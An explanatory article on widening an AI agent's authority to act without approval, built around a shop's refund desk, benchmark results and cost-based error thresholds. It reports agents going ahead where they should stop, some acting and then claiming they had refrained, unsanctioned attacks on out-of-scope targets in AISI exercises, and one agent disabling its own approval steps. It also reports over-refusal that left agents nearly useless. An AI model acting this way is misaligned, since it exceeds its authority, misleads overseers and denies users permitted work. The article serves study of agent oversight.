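# When can an AI agent's authority to act without approval be widened? What measured error rates can and cannot justify

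## What is an AI agent's authority, and what does it mean to widen it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. Some actions only fetch information, while others send a message, move money or erase a record. Whoever runs the agent has to decide which kinds of action a person must approve first. An agent's authority is the set of actions it may carry out without a person approving each one, within any limits on amount, scope or time. Widening that authority means adding actions to the set or loosening the limits, and narrowing it means the reverse.

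Suppose an online shop runs such an agent on its support desk. The agent reads incoming tickets and drafts replies. It can also close duplicate tickets, pay refunds and delete customer accounts, but each of these three actions currently waits until a member of staff approves or rejects it. The staff approve nearly all of them. Customers complain about the wait, and the support manager would like the agent to take some of these actions without approval. She has to decide which ones to allow, up to what amount, and on what evidence.

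### Where the approval step sits

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model plus tools plus instructions. The tools are ordinary functions, such as one that looks up an order or one that pays a refund. The model itself produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a request containing the tool's name and the values to fill in (for example, pay_refund, order 4471, $38). The program around the model reads this request and runs the function. An approval step fits between the request and its execution, before any money has moved.

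OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, describes a case much like the shop's. A customer asks to cancel order 123. The model calls cancel_order, a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, so the software records an interruption instead of running the function. It returns the pending call and a saved state of the run to the developer's application. After the application approves or rejects the call, the run resumes from where it stopped. The developer can store the state and load it later, so the review can take a minute or a day. An automatic policy can also make the decision in place of a human.

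An approval setting can be more specific than on or off. OpenAI's *人間の介入(HITL)*, the Japanese edition of a guide to the company's agent software, includes an email tool that checks the subject line to determine whether approval is needed. The Chinese edition documents an option called always_approve, which stores one approval and applies it to future calls, so an employee can widen the agent's authority with a single click and no testing.

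### Capability, permission and authority

People often confuse an agent's capability, permission and authority. Capability is what the agent can do competently, permission is what its credentials allow, and authority is what it may do without sign-off. The shop's agent may apply the refund policy very well, and its login to the payment system may allow refunds of any size, but it still has no authority to pay any.

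Each of these can change without the others. A new model can raise the agent's capability. An engineer who gives the agent an administrator's login to get around a bug expands its permission, probably without thinking of this as a decision about the agent. When the manager switches off approval for refunds, she widens the agent's authority without changing the model or the login.

The difference between permission and authority can be left loosely defined for human staff. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an employee may have both the technical means and the formal right to do something and still hold back, because the case looks odd or because they could lose their job over a mistake. Software does not have those restraints. A new hire whose login can delete any account will usually know to ask first, but for an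 agent, somebody has to write that rule down and enforce it.

Terms for these things vary across the literature. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use "agency" for what a system can perceive and affect, and "autonomy" for how much it acts without people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level by the most complex task it completes above a target success rate. Definitions like this are more troublesome because they measure capability, so a better model becomes more autonomous without anyone having decided to let it do more.

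Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied its own staff's use of the agent from August to December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. But Anthropic is assessing its own product, and interventions could also have fallen because people watched less closely, though the rising success rate is some evidence against that.

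### Five roles for the person in charge

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists three ways to grade an agent's autonomy: by its task performance, by its role toward its user, or by the user's role toward it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use the third in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They imagine giving one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, the same request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and describe how it would work under each of five user roles. The right-hand column below applies these roles to the shop.

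| Role of the person | The research agent | The shop's agent, given a refund request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises on demand; the person does the planning | An employee handles the ticket and clicks for a policy lookup |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the person edits; both work in parallel, and the person can take over | The agent gathers the order history while the employee writes to the customer |
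| Consultant | Plans and works by itself but asks for direction; the person can comment or pause it | The agent runs the case and asks how lenient to be about a late return |
| Approver | Stops only when it is stuck, needs a login, or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The agent prepares the refund and waits for a yes or no |
| Observer | Delivers the finished report; the person has an activity log and an off-switch | The agent pays, and the employee can read about it afterwards |

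In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" is whoever made the request. When the scheme is applied to a support desk, that is the customer, but a shop employee approves refunds. It makes more sense to apply the five roles to the employee.

The shop's staff are approvers for all three actions today. If the manager stops requiring approval for refunds, the staff become observers for refunds and remain approvers for the other two actions. Safin and Balta also let the level differ from step to step within one workflow. Their observer can intervene in a running case, whereas the observer in the original scheme can only shut the whole agent off.

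Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and even a weak one, such as a calculator agent working in the background, can run unattended if its job is narrow enough. They ran no experiment, but they give five workable descriptions of the same agent, which is enough to show that developers have a choice. The descriptions don't establish which choice is right for a given agent, and Feng and colleagues say explicitly that they are describing, not prescribing.

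Their own proposal for measuring autonomy still depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent passes a success threshold, and assigns the level based on the help it needed. An agent that passes alone counts as fully autonomous. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, not how much its developer requires it to ask for. The two are compatible if capability sets the maximum level of autonomy and the developer chooses a level at or below it.

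Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent acts alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its reach has to shrink to what the model can handle unaided. A stronger model can justify less oversight because it makes fewer errors. In one of their examples, a public-sector organisation uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. A domain expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier improved, the expected frequency of misdirected items fell below the level that warranted checking everything, so the production version replaced this checkpoint with a rule that sends only low-confidence items to an expert. The shop's manager faces the same kind of decision. Safin and Balta give neither the error rate nor the threshold, so a reader cannot tell whether removing the checkpoint was a good decision.

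### More than one way to widen

The five roles form a reasonable scale of authority for a single action, but an agent's overall authority varies along more than one dimension. Shajari represents it as eleven components, including the permitted actions, the resources they involve, value limits, approval requirements and a period of validity. His prototype covers only simulated trading, so it provides no evidence about support desks, but this way of recording authority suits them well.

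The useful unit for setting an agent's authority is the action class, a group of actions with similar consequences when wrong. A $15 refund and a $900 refund go through the same tool but belong in different classes. The manager could let the agent close duplicates alone and leave refunds as they are. She could allow refunds up to $50, or only to customers whose accounts are at least a year old, or only for a two-week trial during office hours, when someone is around to notice trouble. Each of these options would widen the agent's current authority without changing the rules for account deletion.

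Some changes to an agent's authority neither widen nor narrow it. Shajari defines one grant of authority, A, as contained in another, B, when A is no more permissive than B on any dimension, so that B allows every request A allows. In many pairs, neither grant contains the other. For example, A might allow any refund up to $20, while B allows refunds up to $50 but only to customers of at least a year's standing. A $15 refund to a new customer passes only under A, and a $40 refund to a long-standing customer passes only under B. If the shop moves from A to B, its experience under A covers refunds of up to $20 to long-standing customers. It has no record of the agent paying them $20 to $50 without approval, so it needs fresh evidence for those refunds.

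Reversibility is a little different because it is a property of the action. Safin and Balta insist that who approves an action does not affect whether anyone can undo it. For example, a manager's signature does not make a deleted account easier to restore. The shop can, however, change the action. If "delete" means "deactivate now, erase after 30 days", staff have 30 days to repair a wrong deletion. Safin and Balta call this write staging, which puts a draft or pending layer between the agent's action and the permanent record.

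They also describe a way to enforce limits. If the $50 ceiling appears only in the model's instructions, it depends on the model following them. The shop can instead make the refund tool reject any larger amount, whatever the model writes. In the terms used above, this reduces the agent's permission to match its authority.

### Words for tests and errors

Before the shop lets the agent pay anyone unsupervised, it will want to test the agent, usually with fixtures. A fixture is a repeatable test case with a fixed starting state, a known right answer and, usually, simulated tools. In one fixture, an invented customer asks for a refund on headphones delivered 45 days ago, but the shop's policy allows only 30 days. The right answer is to decline or pass the case to a person. If the agent calls the simulated refund tool, the tool records the call and moves no money.

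If the agent pays anyway, that is a false action, meaning one it should not have taken because it was wrong, unauthorised or should have gone to a person. Refusing a refund that was due is also a mistake, and the customer will mind it more, but it is a failure to act, so it does not count as a false action.

The other two terms, "miss" and "false block", describe errors made by the person or automatic check that reviews the agent's actions. A miss is a dangerous action that gets approved. For example, a customer writes "please take me off your list", meaning the newsletter, the agent proposes to delete her account, and the employee on duty approves. A false block is a harmless action that gets rejected. For example, two tickets come in about the same late parcel, the agent proposes to close the second, and the employee rejects the closure because the subject lines differ.

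In the newsletter case, the customer was harmed only because the agent made a wrong proposal and the reviewer missed it. If 2 in 100 of the agent's proposals are wrong and the reviewer misses a quarter of those, 1 proposal in 200 would do harm. Without the reviewer, 1 in 50 would.

### What makes the question hard

Approval takes time and attention. Each request pulls a member of staff away from other work while a customer waits. Attention runs out before time does, since people who approve requests all day often stop reading them. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none produces unbounded autonomy. It recommends pausing only where human judgment changes the outcome. On some tasks, a person may even make things worse. Feng and colleagues raise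 the case of a user who steps in on material too complex for them to follow and adds errors the agent would have avoided.

When an agent acts without approval, its errors take effect at once. A mistaken refund, for example, leaves the shop's account before anyone looks at it. Errors can also build on each other when nobody intervenes between steps. If the agent mistakes a separate complaint about a missing parcel for a duplicate and closes the ticket, the refund that should have followed is never considered. The harm from an error varies enormously, from a wrongly closed ticket to a wrongly deleted account.

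OpenAI's guide lists cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments among the actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It does not specify how much confidence is enough or which measurements should support it.

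## What is a false-action rate, and how do current agents score?

Suppose the support manager tests her agent and hears that it has "a 5% error rate". She cannot use the number until she knows what it is 5% of. The most useful error rate for her purpose is the false-action rate, which is the share of cases calling for restraint in which the agent acts anyway. A case calls for restraint when the agent should decline, ask, or pass the ticket to a person.

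### One agent, four error rates

Suppose the agent has a false-action rate of 5%, meaning it pays in 5% of the refund cases where it should hold back, and it pays in 90% of the cases where a refund is due. The shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day, and the agent should hold back on 20 of them. It wrongly pays 1 of those 20 and rightly pays 882 of the other 980. Its error rate is therefore 0.11% per payment made (1 in 883) and 0.1% per request handled (1 in 1,000). If the shop's traffic doubles, the number of wrong payments rises from one a day to two.

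A seller of the agent could truthfully quote the 0.11%, but that number depends on the shop's customers as much as on the agent. If f is the false-action rate, a is the share of cases where action is due in which the agent acts, and r is the share of all cases that call for restraint, then wrong actions make up fr / (fr + a(1 − r)) of all actions. In the table, f stays at 5% and a at 90%, and only r changes.

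| Share of requests calling for restraint | Wrong payments per 1,000 requests | Right payments per 1,000 requests | Wrong share of all payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 | 882 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 25 | 450 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 40 | 180 | 18% |

Test suites are often split evenly between cases that call for payment and cases that call for restraint, because their designers want plenty of both. In ordinary refund traffic, the share that calls for restraint is probably closer to 2%. That share could reach 80% if the shop adds a self-service button that pays the simple refunds, because the agent would get only the remaining cases, and most of those may call for restraint. Its error rate per payment would then rise about 160-fold, even though the agent had not changed.

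The same arithmetic limits what the manager can learn from her approval log, even if her staff approve nearly everything the agent proposes. If they correctly reject 0.11% of its proposed refunds, the log could come from the agent described above. It could also come from an agent that proposes to pay every bad request it sees, if only 1 request in 1,000 were bad. The manager cannot tell the two apart from the log because it omits the cases in which an agent rightly held back. If a refund trick then spread on a forum and bad requests rose to 2%, 0.11% of the careful agent's proposed refunds would be wrong, compared with 2.2% of the other agent's.

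The manager also has to decide whether to count an action when the agent requests it or only when the software carries it out. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, using simulated workflows where the tool checked for a valid authorisation before acting. When the authorisation was invalid, two models, Nemotron and Llama, still requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but the tool carried out none of these requests. The manager needs the rate of executed actions to estimate losses under the present limits. If she is considering raising a limit, she needs the rate of requests, because the limit may be the only thing preventing those actions from being carried out.

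The false-action rate leaves out one kind of false action, in which the agent is right to pay but gets the amount wrong, such as paying a customer $83 when she is owed $38. These errors need a separate rate, measured per payment made.

### The same task with one thing changed

An agent that never acts would pass a test made up only of restraint cases, with a false-action rate of zero, but it would pay nobody. Paired tests prevent this. The fixture with the headphones delivered 45 days ago, under a 30-day refund policy, has a twin with the same customer, message and order, except that the headphones arrived 20 days ago. The agent gets credit only if it pays in the 20-day case and holds back in the 45-day case. An agent that always pays or always refuses scores zero on such pairs. One that ignores the ticket and pays with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at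 most 25%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of this sort across 42 simulated environments for *AGENTABSTAIN*. The two tasks in each pair differ in one element of the request, the stored records or the available tools. The change might remove a needed detail, make two instructions contradict each other, break a tool, or plant a record that conflicts with another. They ran 17 models once on each task. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. They passed both tasks in 45.7% of pairs, and no model reached 60%.

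An agent may also hold back because it cannot do the task at all, which deserves no credit as restraint. Liu and colleagues therefore report a conditioned abstention rate, which counts only the pairs whose should-act half the model passed. A selection of their results:

| Model | Both halves right | Conditioned abstention rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
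| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

The two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, are effectively tied overall. Gemini passed 90.5% of the should-act tasks and 65.4% of the should-abstain tasks, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only one of the 17 models to do better at abstaining than at acting. A shop might prefer Gemini for drafting replies, but Opus looks better for deleting accounts, at least on this test.

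More competent models also don't seem to be more restrained. GPT-5.5 got more pairs right than GPT-5, yet it abstained less often on the pairs where it could do the task. Within a typical model, passing the should-act half of a pair went with a slightly lower chance of passing the other half (an average correlation of −0.10). Stronger models may well make fewer errors in carrying out a task, but these results give little reason to assume they make fewer errors in deciding whether to do it, which bears on Safin and Balta's case for overseeing them less.

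In Liu and colleagues' results, the closest figure to a false-action rate is about 22% of the should-abstain runs. The agent simply went ahead in 19.7% of these runs, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refrained. Subtracting the 59.1% abstention success rate from 100% gives 41%, which is too high because an abstention counts as successful only if the agent explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. In 17.8% of the runs, the agent took no critical action but did not say that it was holding back. Even 22% is only a rough estimate, because half of the tasks ask only for a report and involve no change to any record.

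The 2.6% matters more than its size suggests, because a manager who reads only the agent's replies would count those runs as successes. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The evaluation caught such cases by checking the record of tool calls as well as the closing message, and the shop should do the same. In another task, three models called a bank-transfer tool for $5,000,000, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

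Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents take more care when an action changes something. Models passed 58.5% of the should-abstain tasks that involved changing records and 61.8% of those that involved only requests for information. Agents often failed even when they had the information they needed. Where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned it. In the shop example, an agent would be making this mistake if it looked up an order, retrieved a line showing last week's refund, and issued the refund again.

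### Too little restraint and too much

Results from paired tests depend heavily on what the designers put into the pairs. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios from personnel administration and IT operations. In 120 of them, the agent lacked a needed detail, could not confirm the current situation, or had no authorisation. The other 24 were matched scenarios that supplied what was missing.

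They use three measures. The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent blocks or pauses the action. The usability rate is the share of safe scenarios in which it completes the job without needless friction. The informed-refusal rate is the share of blocks that name what is missing. "I can't process this" would not count as an informed refusal, but "the order is past the 30-day limit, so a supervisor has to approve it" would. An agent that refuses everything has a safety rate of 100%, so the safety rate means little without the usability rate.

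Each model ran in three conditions: with no policy on pausing, with a written instruction to pause when something was missing, and with a checkpoint in the software. The checkpoint intercepts each tool call, checks for missing fields, tries to confirm the current state, and has a separate model judge whether the user authorised the action. Each cell gives the safety rate, then the usability rate.

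| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

The written instruction raised GPT-4o's safety rate by 30 points but made it nearly useless, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro more usable. A manager who adds "always check before paying" to her agent's instructions could get either result, and would have to measure both safety and usability to find out which.

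There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one moves the usability rate by about 4 points, and GPT-4o's 4% is a single scenario. The drop from 19 successes to 1 is too big to dismiss, but a difference between 75% and 79% is not meaningful. The informed-refusal rate without a policy was 49% for Llama and 80% for GPT-4o, as estimated by a language model acting as judge. Under the checkpoint, it was 100% for every model, but this results from the checkpoint's design and is not a finding about the models.

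Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the checkpoint's safety-rate ceiling of around 90% to scenarios in which the agent refused by itself and never called the tool, so the checkpoint had nothing to block. If they are right, some of the remaining 10% of scenarios were harmless, and subtracting the safety rate from 100% would overstate the false-action rate.

The subtraction is more reasonable without a policy, and it shows how much the mix of cases matters. GPT-4o went ahead in 56 of the 120 hazardous scenarios and completed 19 of the 24 safe ones, so about three quarters of its 75 actions were wrong. If an agent with the same two rates worked on the shop's refund desk, where it should stop on 2% of requests, about 1.2% of its payments would be wrong. That sounds tolerable, but the agent would still go ahead in almost half of the cases where it should stop.

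Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed opposite tendencies in the two studies. In AgentAbstain, it was better at acting when it should than at abstaining when it should. In *Designing for Doubt*, with no policy, it blocked 69% of the hazardous scenarios and completed only 25% of the safe ones. The studies used different tasks, surrounding software and scoring, so it's hard to say which difference explains the reversal. Calling a model "cautious" or "reckless" is therefore not very informative without naming the test.

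### Running the same case five times

Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, so their results don't show whether an agent that passed a task would pass it again. This uncertainty is in addition to ordinary sampling error. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refunds the 45-day-old headphones in one run out of five. It would usually pass a single run, and the manager would conclude that it follows the 30-day limit.

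Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks, running every task five times. GAIA consists of 165 general research and file-handling tasks. τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds, cancellations and changed bookings, and is the closest match in this literature to the shop's support desk. They used only 26 τ-bench tasks, after dropping those with known errors such as wrong answer keys.

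Their twelve metrics fall under four headings. Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness covers how the agent performs when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the request. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a constraint and how bad the breach is.

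Their score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Five successes out of five give 1, and so do five failures. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score penalizes small inconsistencies heavily. It also measures only repeatability, so an agent that wrongly refunds the headphones every time scores 1.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy climbed. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Outcomes still varied from run to run when Rabanser and colleagues set the models to minimise deliberate randomness where the provider allowed it. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

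Recent models broke constraints markedly less often, and serious violations were rare. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call such violations among the most persistent gaps in reliability, but they cite an earlier version of the study that covered fewer models, and the final version is more encouraging. On the customer-service tasks, a language model checked the full record of each run for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to talk their way around a policy. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. This matters for the shop because refunds are the action its manager would most like the agent to take without approval. Some of these violations will be wrong amounts on refunds that were due, which a false-action rate would miss.

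Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, but exclude safety because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic 1% of the time would lose almost no points. The scores published in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* support this concern. The agents ranked second and third have nearly the same accuracy (79% and 80%) and overall reliability (0.86 and 0.85), but one broke a constraint in about 6% of tasks and the other in about 1%. The agent ranked last broke a constraint in about a third of its tasks, yet adding its safety score to the average would raise its reliability from 0.69 to 0.71.

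The safety score has a similar weakness. It is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent with minor violations in 20% of tasks therefore scores 0.95, the same as an agent with serious violations in 5% of tasks. If the first agent sends receipts in the wrong format and the second deletes accounts, the manager will not consider them equally safe. She would do better to check how often each kind of violation occurs.

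### Agents that leave their assigned task

The tests so far give an agent a decision to make and record what it does. Agents have also taken actions that no test was designed to prompt. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks were off. AISI has found no resulting harm.

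This incident's rate also depends on what is counted. Counting runs gives 8%, while counting actions gives 19 in 122 runs. Most of those actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they should not be treated as 19 independent failures. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

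In September, AISI published a follow-up run entirely in simulation, again with the cyber safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out what was in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI says the main limitation is that a model may behave differently once it spots signs of a simulation. These rates also don't cover the later GPT-6.2 Astra, described in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

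On these numbers, Astra looks several times worse than Sol. OpenAI reports the reverse from its own simulation of internal coding tasks, where Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra, across 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. Astra was therefore flagged about once per 1,600 tasks in OpenAI's simulation, but carried out an attack in more than a quarter of its runs in AISI's.

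Both results can be right. Most coding tasks probably give an agent little chance to go out of bounds, so a rate per task depends on how often the chance arises as well as how often the agent takes it. The same is true of the shop's rate per request. In AISI's exercise, such chances were common. The two results also counted different things, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. The shop's tickets surely resemble ordinary coding work more than a hacking exercise, so one in 1,600 is the more natural comparison. But the manager would want to read the flagged cases as well as count them. In one, according to Socket, Astra enabled every available action, disabled the approval step for each, and then scheduled an automation.

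## How low must the error rate be for each kind of action?

An agent that makes one mistake in 1,600 actions is far more accurate than the shop needs for closing duplicate tickets, but its error rate is about twelve times too high for deleting accounts. The limits differ because wrongly deleting an account costs much more than wrongly closing a ticket. If the manager can roughly estimate what a wrong action and a review each cost, she can calculate the highest error rate at which the agent should act alone.

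### Acting alone against asking first

Let p be the chance that an action the agent proposes is wrong, and L the average loss when a wrong action goes through. If nobody reviews the proposals, each one costs the shop pL on average. With a 3% chance of error and a $50 loss, that is $1.50 per refund.

Let r be the cost of one review. The reviewer misses a share m of the wrong proposals. Each miss still causes the full loss L, which adds pmL to the average cost per proposal. The reviewer also wrongly blocks a share f of the good proposals. Each false block costs B, because a customer waits and writes in again, which adds (1 − p)fB. Review therefore costs r + pmL + (1 − p)fB per proposal on average.

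If false blocks are rare or cheap enough to ignore, acting alone is cheaper when pL is less than r + pmL. Moving the missed errors to the left gives p(1 − m)L < r, which means that review costs more than the losses it prevents. The error rate must therefore satisfy:

p < r / ((1 − m)L)

Suppose a review takes two minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, so r is $1.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Highest error rate, perfect reviewer | Highest error rate, reviewer who misses half |
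| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close a duplicate ticket | $2 | 50% | 100% |
| Pay a refund | $50 | 2% | 4% |
| Delete an account | $20,000 | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

In the refund row, if 2 refunds in 100 are wrong, the shop loses $100, which is also what it costs to review all 100.

These limits apply to the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong, including refunds of the wrong amount, and not to its false-action rate. The agent with a 5% false-action rate could pay refunds without approval in ordinary traffic, where only 0.11% of its payments were wrong. But if more than about 27% of requests were ones the agent should not act on, more than 2% of its payments would be wrong, and staff would have to start reviewing them again.

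Counting the good actions that reviewers wrongly block raises the error rate limit to (r + fB) / ((1 − m)L + fB), where f is the share of good actions blocked and B is the cost of each wrong block. If staff wrongly reject 5% of good refunds, and each wrong rejection costs $20 in repeat contacts and lost goodwill, the limit for refunds rises from 2% to 3.9%, even if staff catch every bad refund.

The cost of a review also rises when people are busy. At the shop, if each review costs $3 during the Christmas rush because other customers wait longer, the limit for refunds triples to 6%. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing requirement or pay a fee to ask a person. In one worked case, the agent should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a framework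 for auditing agents before deployment, assigns a cost to automatic decisions as well as to escalated ones, so r is properly the extra cost of involving a person.

### When the reviewer misses half the errors

If a reviewer misses half the errors, every limit in the table doubles, because each dollar spent on review prevents half as much loss. For duplicate tickets, the limit reaches 100%, because even if every closure were wrong, a $1 review would save only $1 on average.

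Carelessness among the staff who review refunds would be a strange reason to give the agent more authority. Suppose 3% of proposed refunds are wrong. The expected cost per refund is then $1.50 without review, $1.75 with a reviewer who misses half the errors, and $1 with a perfect reviewer. Dropping the careless review would save 25 cents per refund, while making it perfect at no extra cost would save 75 cents. Improving the review would still be better than dropping it if the improvement added less than 50 cents per refund.

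The fix is often to make errors easier to see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls skimming a rational response when checking takes effort and the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It describes research in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when it was easier to verify or the consequences of an error were more obvious. The shop could show the delivery date, the 30-day limit and any earlier refunds beside the approve button.

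Letting the agent close duplicate tickets without approval might also help staff review refunds and deletions more carefully. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or time-pressured requests can make reviews worse. The calculation for tickets doesn't include this benefit.

Measured miss rates vary widely between settings, so the manager needs to measure her own. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording whether a reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output, or escalated an ambiguous case. The shop could estimate both m and f from these records.

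Lonkar also derives a rule for review, but treats the errors that remain afterwards as a fixed probability rather than a share of the agent's original errors. If 1% of refunds were still wrong after review, regardless of what the agent proposed, the limit would be that 1% plus r/L (2%), or 3%. This version suits reviewers who introduce mistakes. Both versions are derived by arithmetic, and Lonkar reports no data on how reviewers behave.

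### Chow's reject option and Elkan's costs

The rule is much older than AI agents. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some degraded by poor printing or device noise. Chow assigned a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) later gave the best rule for rejecting a character, which means declining to classify it.

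*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a compact form of Chow's rule. If declining to answer costs a fraction c of what an error costs, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. For the shop's refunds, c is $1/$50, or 0.02, so the agent should pay without approval only when it is more than 98% likely to be right, which is the same 2% limit as before.

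Chow's rule applies to one case at a time and needs the true probability of error for each. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these probabilities are impossible to know exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. But according to *Classification with Rejection*, it is enough to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on, so the manager does not need an exact number. If she can establish that fewer than 2% of refunds are wrong, her decision is the same whether the figure is 0.3% or 0.9%.

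Unfamiliarity is another reason to reject a case, besides a high chance of error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. An error rate measured on familiar refund requests is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle a request from the executor of a customer's estate. The shop could send such tickets to a person even if the agent's usual error rate is well below the limit.

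*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) generalised the idea that a decision should depend on costs as well as probabilities. For example, it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should approve a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is below about 23%, but a $1,000 payment only if it is below about 4%.

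The shop can use the same idea to set a refund ceiling. If 1 payment in 883 is wrong and the whole amount is lost, a $1 review that catches every error saves more than it costs only for refunds above $883. This ceiling is right only if large refunds go wrong as rarely as small ones, which is doubtful because people who cheat have more reason to ask for large ones.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank keeps its money in both cases, so the two costs should be equal. The manager could make a similar mistake by counting the $50 kept through a false block as a saving. The shop still owes that money to the customer, but a reviewer who wrongly rejects refunds would look profitable.

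### Why one average error rate misleads

Suppose the manager compares two agents, each of which takes 10,000 actions without review.

| Action | Wrong actions by agent A | Wrong actions by agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 ticket closures | 320 | 80 |
| 1,990 refunds | 20 | 20 |
| 10 account deletions | 0 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Total loss | $1,640 | $21,160 |

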